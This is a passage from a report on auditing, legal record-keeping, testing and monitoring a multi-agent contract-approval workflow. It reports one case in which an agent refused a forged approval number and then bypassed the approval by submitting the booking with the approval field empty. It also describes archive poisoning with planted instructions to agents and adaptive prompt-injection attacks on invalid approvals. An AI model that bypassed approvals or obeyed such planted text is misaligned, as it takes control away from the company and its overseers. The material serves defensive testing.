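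Jing fixed the problem by using a lock that lets only one program write at a time and making each write reach the disk before the next one started. In five repetitions with up to eight programs, the log lost no entries. Each write took about 4.5 times as long, which hardly matters in a workflow where a review takes minutes. A hash chain needs such a lock anyway, because otherwise two programs could both build on the same entry and the next check would wrongly report tampering.

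Searches also slow down as the log grows. At 50,000 lines, Jing's system took 163.83 milliseconds to find the newest record and 676 to find the oldest, because it read the whole file each time. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would produce a log that size within a month or two. Reading the file backwards cut the search for the newest record to 0.83 milliseconds, but finding the oldest still took 228. Someone could therefore slow the system down by repeatedly asking about very old approvals.

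These figures come from a log kept in a plain text file. An ordinary database has locks and an index for finding old records, so a company that keeps its log in one should avoid most of these problems. The company should still test the log by having several programs write a known number of entries at once and counting how many are saved.

### When the archive becomes source material

Author agents often start from an earlier contract, so a mistake in the archive can reach new documents. Suppose version 7 contains the five-year automatic renewal clause that the supplier planted and the signer overlooked. A year later, the author agent drafts the next amendment from the archived text and copies the clause. Program code then compares the draft with the signed contract. This comparison should have exposed the clause the first time, but now both texts contain it, so neither the legal agent nor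 the signer sees it marked as new.

The planted passage could also be an instruction to agents, such as a statement that this supplier's bank details need no confirmation. It was text from an outsider when it arrived in the supplier's email, but in the archive it is part of a document that three reviewers passed and a human signed.

Such a passage can spread quickly. If agents copy it from each affected document into two new ones every year, a single contract leads to a total of 27 affected documents after three years, including the original.

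Nguyen and colleagues list a similar threat, in which someone poisons a shared vector database that agents search for passages close in meaning to a query. They found few established countermeasures in the security frameworks they reviewed. Nobody appears to have tested such an attack on an archive of approved contracts.

The company can start by keeping the origin label on each passage, so that an author agent that finds the renewal clause in the archive would see that it came from the supplier. The signer's approval means that the company accepts this text in this contract, not that agents may follow it as an instruction or reuse it as company wording. For new contracts, the agent should start from the company's template and take only facts such as dates and prices from the archive. To amend the same contract again, the agent needs the signed text, so the approval screen should also mark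 supplier wording that no person has specifically reviewed.

Some bad passages will get through anyway, so the company needs a way to withdraw a document as source material. It usually can't delete a contract, which may still bind both sides. Instead, a person marks it as withdrawn, and the repository stops offering it to agents that draft new documents. People can still read it, and code can still compare later amendments with it. The withdrawal also has to apply to copies in search indexes, summaries and shared memory. Agents shouldn't be allowed to withdraw documents, because a misled agent could withdraw the one contract that proves the correct terms.

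Finally, the company has to find the documents that already drew on the bad one. The repository can record which documents an agent opened while it wrote each draft. Let A₀ contain only the withdrawn contract. Code then repeatedly computes

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∪ {d : the author of d opened a document in Aₙ}

until the set stops growing. The result includes drafts two or three steps removed from the original. It will also include many harmless ones, since an agent may open a contract without using the clause. A search for the clause's wording can show which documents to check first, but it would miss a paraphrase. Once the other side has signed an affected contract, the company can't simply correct it and may have to renegotiate.

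### What the law requires

Some industries and uses of AI have specific rules for such records. An ordinary supplier contract may not fall under any of the three described here, but tax and commercial law usually set a retention period.

#### US rules for drugs, devices and food

*Part 11* (1997) of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, sets rules for many electronic records that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires, such as a drug's production records. The company must keep a computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail, and changes to a record must not hide its earlier contents. A signature must show the signer's name, the time of signing and what the signature means, such as review or approval. In a way similar to binding, the company must also link each signature to its record so that nobody can move it to another record by ordinary means.

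An agent almost certainly can't give an electronic signature under Part 11, where the signature stands for an individual's handwritten one and belongs to one individual. The definition includes a signature "authorized by an individual", so a company might argue that an employee can let an agent apply theirs. That argument is weak because only the signature's genuine owner may use it.

Part 11 is less clear about approvals that no regulation requires anyone to sign. An approver agent could perhaps give such an approval as an ordinary workflow step. The audit trail would probably have to include it, because the trail covers actions that create or change a record, but the rules were written for human operators and don't mention agents.

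According to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2026), a guide from a software vendor, the FDA has suspended enforcement of Part 11's requirements on validation, audit trails, retention and copying for active systems. The signature rules aren't on that list, and the FDA's other record-keeping rules still apply.

#### US rules for securities brokers

Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires securities brokers and dealers to keep written agreements about their business for at least three years. The same period applies to business communications "and any approvals thereof". They must keep some other records for six years.

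An electronic system must either keep a complete audit trail of changes and deletions or store records in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase. The SEC explains that the first option lets many firms use the systems they already have. The system must also automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately, so a log that loses entries without detection would probably not qualify.

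The rule doesn't limit "approvals" to those given by people, so a broker should keep an agent's approval of a letter for as long as the letter itself. The audit trail has to identify "the individual" who created or changed a record only "if applicable", so it is unclear what the trail must show about an agent. A firm can avoid the question by recording both the agent and the employee responsible for it.

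#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies across industries, but its logging duty covers only high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Companies that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the system, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

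Neither duty applies yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), both start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. For most systems already on the market by then, the duties will apply only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

A chain that approves supplier contracts is probably not high-risk, whereas one that decides on promotions from personnel files probably is. For a high-risk chain, Article 12 requires the log to record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. It doesn't say that the log must contain each agent's approval, but an approval that settles someone's promotion would be hard to leave out. The article doesn't require a signature, and only certain biometric systems have to log which people verified a result.

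Six months is too short for most contracts in any case. A dispute over the renewal clause might not begin until the five years are nearly over, so the company should keep the approval record and its log entries for as long as it keeps the contract.

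## Testing the workflow before and after release

An archive helps a company find out what went wrong with a contract, but testing can find many of the same faults earlier. The tests run on a copy of the chain that handles invented contracts and can't email real suppliers. The copy has to include every agent and tool because, as Reid and colleagues point out, agents that each pass their own tests can still fail together.

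### Pairs that differ in one field

Each test consists of two runs. In the first, version 7 of the €40,000 amendment goes through unchanged and must reach both the archive and the supplier. In the second, the tester changes one field, and the chain must reject the document. The changed document keeps its approval number, because the chain might otherwise reject it for the missing number without detecting the changed field.

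| Part of the chain | Altered field | State after a correct refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Author agent's draft | Payment term: 30 days instead of 60 | Back in draft before any agent reviews it |
| Handoff to the legal agent | One character of the digest | Handoff stopped, person alerted |
| Legal agent | Liability clause: now has a cap | Back in draft, with legal's objection |
| Finance agent | Days of work for the same price: 20 instead of 40 | Back in draft, with finance's objection |
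| Security agent | Systems the supplier may use: one more | Back in draft, with security's objection |
| Verdict sent to the workflow tool | Version in the finance verdict: 6 instead of 7 | Still in review |
| Human signature | Signer: someone who edited version 7 | Not approved |
| Filing by the archive agent | Bank account: changed after approval | Nothing new in the archive, approval unused |
| Sending to the supplier | Recipient: an unknown address | Nothing in the mail server's list of sent messages |

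The approver agent never signs this amendment, so it needs its own pair of tests. In the first, the agent should sign an amendment of €20,000. In the second, the tester adds an earlier amendment of €10,000 to the supplier's record, and the same €20,000 amendment should go to a human.

The tester should also confirm that the intended check made the refusal, for example by switching that check off in the copy and repeating the run. If the chain still refuses, another check is blocking the document or the test never reached the intended one. The tests should also include altered documents that ought to succeed, such as a version with a corrected date and fresh approvals, to confirm that the chain accepts legitimate changes.

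Reid and colleagues also recommend deliberately causing faults, such as late answers, contradictory results and unresponsive agents, where agents and tools meet. In the contract chain, a test could make the finance agent miss its deadline. The amendment should then wait for a person.

Test results should come from the repository, the approval records and the mail server, not from the agents' reports. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A test that relied on the agents' final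 answers would have missed many of these successful attacks.

### Five measures

The company should count five things:

- The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs that end with the attacker's intended effect, such as a payment to the wrong account.
- Unsafe actions are forbidden actions that take effect in any run, including those that an agent takes by mistake.
- A bypassed review occurs when a document moves on without a genuine review of that version, even if the gate blocks it later.
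- False denials show how often the checks get in the way of honest work.
- Completed legitimate work is the share of honest runs that end in the correct state. It can be low even without false denials, because agents also fail at tasks that no check refused.

The invented results below are for three systems, each of which handled 100 honest and 100 attacked documents. The table counts the documents affected.

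| Measure | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack successes | 0 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Unsafe actions | 0 of 200 | 5 of 200 | 24 of 200 |
| Bypassed reviews | 0 of 200 | 11 of 200 | 31 of 200 |
| False denials | 100 of 100 | 7 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Completed legitimate work | 0 of 100 | 86 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

System A looks safest in the first three rows only because it refuses everything. A gate that fails closed would do this if its approval database were down. System B is the only one worth considering, but its 11 bypassed reviews are a concern. The gate is stopping documents that the reviewers should have caught, so a gap in the gate would do more damage than you would expect from the two successful attacks.

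### How many runs are enough

Suppose the chain refuses all 300 altered documents in a test. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If 1% of attacks succeed, a test of 300 attacked documents still has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. At 95% confidence, a clean test of that size therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%, and 100 of 10,000 attacked documents could still get through. A test of n runs without a failure rules out rates above roughly 3/n, so ruling out rates above 0.1% requires about 3,000 runs without a failure. The same calculation applies to false denials. If a test of 50 honest documents produces none, the false denial rate could still be almost 6%.

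The company can afford to test the gate thousands of times because it can send test requests to the gate directly. Running the whole chain costs more, so the company will have to make do with fewer runs and accept greater uncertainty about the agents.

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success here, as they do against prompt rules. An attacker with a 2% chance per attempt has a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). At 1% per attempt, the highest rate consistent with the 300 clean runs, the chance is still about 39%.

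Real attack attempts are often not independent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with its reasoning mode on, 0.3% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt had independently had a 0.3% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 18 scenarios. It succeeded in only 7 because the successes were concentrated in a few weak scenarios.

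A company should therefore spread its 300 test runs over many contracts. Thirty runs on each of ten contracts could miss a type of contract on which the workflow often fails, and an attacker who finds that type will succeed sooner than the average failure rate suggests.

### WeClawArena

*WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on workflows with approvals. Each agent works for a different person and can see only that person's files. The 124 tasks cover purchasing, auctions, travel bookings, software changes, clinical cases and trading. The purchasing tasks are closest to the contract chain. In them, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent agree on terms, a finance agent approves them, and the three final records must match on the item, quantity, price and approval number.

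Every task has one version without an attack and four with one, for 620 cases in total. The attacks are meant to disrupt the agents' cooperation, plant false evidence, extract private data or get an agent to act on an invalid approval. Code checked whether the agents completed the task, and GPT-5.2 judged from the recorded evidence whether the attack caused the intended harm.

| Model | Honest tasks completed | Attacked tasks completed | Attack success rate, all attacks | Attack success rate, invalid approvals |
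|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.3% | 46.6% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 51.6% | 30.5% | 40.5% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4% | 33.3% | 25.9% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.7% | 15.1% | 51.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 32.3% | 25.4% | 29.1% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29.0% | 25.0% | 55.6% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 21.0% | 8.3% | 39.9% | 80.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 20.2% | 10.3% | 32.9% | 29.2% |

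Invalid approvals were the most successful kind of attack overall, succeeding in 400 of 939 runs. Kimi K2 Thinking resisted them better than every model except Claude Opus 4.7, but completed the fewest honest tasks.

Much of the apparent safety in these results comes from agents that failed their tasks. The attack failed in 2,591 of the 3,743 attacked runs that GPT-5.2 judged, but the agents also failed their task in 1,951 of those. They resisted the attack and finished the work in only 640 runs. In another 117, they finished the work but also caused the harm, so a company that measured only task completion would have counted these runs as successes.

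In one travel booking, the trip organiser's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, refused to use a forged approval number and collected new consents from the travellers. It then bypassed the approval by submitting the booking with the approval field empty, and the booking went through. A gate that required a valid approval record would have blocked the booking, so a test plan should include empty approval fields as well as false approval numbers.

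The choice of judge also affects the lowest success rates. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, planted evidence never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in 105 runs, but with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, it succeeded in two of the same runs. Even if GPT-5.2 was right, no successes in 105 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.8%. A company can avoid most of this uncertainty by having code check the final records.

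Wang and colleagues recorded the agents' actions without intervening, so the results reflect the agents' judgment more than the safety of a workflow with a strict gate. The attacks were also fixed in advance.

### Why fixed attack lists overstate safety

A defence can recognise every attack on a public list and still fail once an attacker rewrites one. *AutoDojo* (2026) simulates this by having a language model revise each attack. PIGuard, a filter for planted instructions, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the revised attacks succeeded. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences that had done well on fixed attacks. In *AttriGuard* (2026), several other defences weakened in the same way, while the paper's own defence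 still let through 6.56% or 9.84% of attacks, depending on the model.

Checks outside the model seem to hold up better. In *AutoDojo*, five defences nearly stopped the fixed attacks, but only Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy, also withstood the revised ones. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), attacks adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for standard attacks, but the researchers tried only one adapted attack. Progent also reduced the share of work completed from 47.5% to 20.8% in chat tasks and from 56.3% to 28.5% in office tasks.

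A stronger attacker can reverse the ranking of two models. In Anthropic's coding test, the first attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Claude Opus 5. A version of the attacker that had trained for longer succeeded in 56.87% and 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios. The models were tested without Anthropic's additional filters, and both attackers had practised on the test scenarios, which real attackers can rarely do. Still, a company that chose Opus 5 based on the first result would have chosen the model that did worse against the stronger attacker.

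A failed search for attacks doesn't prove that a workflow is safe. In *RAISED* (2026), a study of how to train agents to resist injection, an automated attacker couldn't improve because it received no useful feedback. The study therefore doesn't count this failure as evidence that the training method withstands attackers who adapt.

To test the contract chain, the company should give a tester a copy of the system, let them see each refusal, and allow a set number of further attempts. It should add successful attacks to its permanent test set. It should also withhold some contracts from the tester so that it can later check whether its repairs work on unfamiliar documents.

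### Repeating the tests after a change

Test results apply only to the combination of models, tools and review order that the company tested. A different model may follow instructions that the old one ignored, an updated mail program may accept a second recipient, and a new review order can change how much reviewers influence each other.

The model answering a request can change without any action by the company. In Anthropic's test with the stronger attacker, a safety filter sent about 64% of the requests for Claude Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The company should therefore log which model gave each answer and repeat the tests when the share of answers from each model changes.

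The company needs to rerun all the pairs after it adopts a new model or changes the order of review. After changing one tool, it can start with the pairs for that tool and for the handoffs immediately before and after it, then rerun the rest before release.

Comparing the same pairs before and after a change to the workflow makes small effects easier to see. Suppose 9 of 300 pairs give a different result, 8 for the worse and 1 for the better. If the change had no real effect, and a differing result was as likely to be worse as better, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The company should investigate the eight failures in any case.

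### Signs of manipulation in daily use

Some attacks will first appear after release. In the six-agent pipeline mentioned earlier, Paul and Nandy added a detector that watched for unexpected recipients, unusual numbers of messages and steps in the wrong order. Attacks that misdirected the coordinating agent fell from 28% to 4.5%. Attacks through tool outputs fell only from 43% to 38%, presumably because a misled agent can write a false report without changing who sends messages to whom. The test used models from 2024 and a fixed set of 50 attacks of each type.

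In the contract chain, a person should look into events such as these:

- The gate refuses a request for a recipient or an action that has nothing to do with the contract. The refusal prevents the harm, but planted text may have reached an agent.
- A reviewing agent gives its verdict without having opened the signed contract or the buyer's form.
- An agent repeatedly tries to open other suppliers' documents.
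- Several amendments from one supplier come in just below the limit for a human signature.
- A supplier's bank account changes shortly before a payment.

All of these can have innocent explanations, so an alert should start an inquiry and not automatically cancel the contract.

The company also has to monitor its human signers. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long requests wait, how long people spend on each one and how often they overrule the system. They also suggest adding documents with known errors to the normal queue. If a signer catches 15 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 51% to 91%. The gate has to recognise the planted documents and block them even if the signer approves them.

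### Reconstructing a finished workflow

A complete log is of little use if nobody can follow it. Reid and colleagues recommend regularly choosing some finished workflows and asking reviewers to work out what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. They would measure the reviewers' accuracy, time taken, missed handoffs and confidence. They don't report results from such an exercise.

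For the amendment, the company could give the log and the documents to an employee who had no part in the approval. The employee would have to explain who overruled the objection about the notice period, why version 2 went back to the author agent, where the price came from and which file the supplier received. Someone else would prepare the answers in advance from the original records.

Suppose the workflow had 12 handoffs and the employee finds only 9 of them, but is certain that the account is complete. The three missed handoffs show where the records are hard to follow. The employee's overconfidence is a separate problem, because in a real investigation they would have stopped looking too early. If several people miss the same handoff, the company should improve the log or the search tools instead of training the employees.

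Some of the exercises should include a planted fault, such as a review that never took place. Without a fault, a reviewer may describe a contract correctly just by assuming that everyone followed the usual procedure.

### What to do about a suspect approval

Suppose the company filed and sent version 7 on Tuesday, and on Thursday the supplier says it doesn't recognise the bank account in the contract. The company doesn't yet know whether this is an attack or a mistake, but the first steps are the same:

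1. Stop further damage. The accounts department holds all payments to the supplier, and the gate refuses every request that concerns the contract. Reid and colleagues say reviewers need the authority to pause a workflow, revoke access to tools and undo prepared actions. They also warn that helpers can keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. Blocking actions at the gate stops those helpers from acting too.
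2. Withdraw the approval. The workflow tool marks the approval records for version 7 as withdrawn, which prevents any action that hasn't happened yet. People have to deal with the rest, for example by asking the bank to return a payment and asking a lawyer whether the signed contract is binding. The repository also stops offering version 7 as source material.
3. Trace the error in both directions. An investigator follows the bank account back through the versions to the point where it first appeared, and notes which checks should have caught it. The investigator then looks for other contracts with the same account and for drafts based on version 7. If a reviewing agent passed a clear error, its other recent verdicts need checking as well. Reid and colleagues note that there may be no single decisive step, because harm can result from several actions that were each reasonable.
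4. Review the corrected contract from the beginning. The agents review it independently, as before, but on different models if possible. A person who didn't sign version 7 decides on the new version.

The investigator should save the logs and the agents' stored memory before anyone restarts or repairs the system. An agent's explanation of what it did isn't a substitute for these records, since whatever misled the agent may also affect the explanation.

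Testers then add the error to the test plan as a new pair of documents, one altered and one unaltered. The chain shouldn't handle similar contracts again until it rejects the altered document and still finishes processing the unaltered one.

Anyone who works with the chain should be able to stop it, but only a few named people should be able to restart it. False alarms will sometimes delay legitimate contracts as a result. The company should rehearse the procedure and measure the time from the alarm to the last action that gets through. If the chain sends a contract every ten minutes and takes two hours to stop, about 12 more contracts will go out after the alarm.
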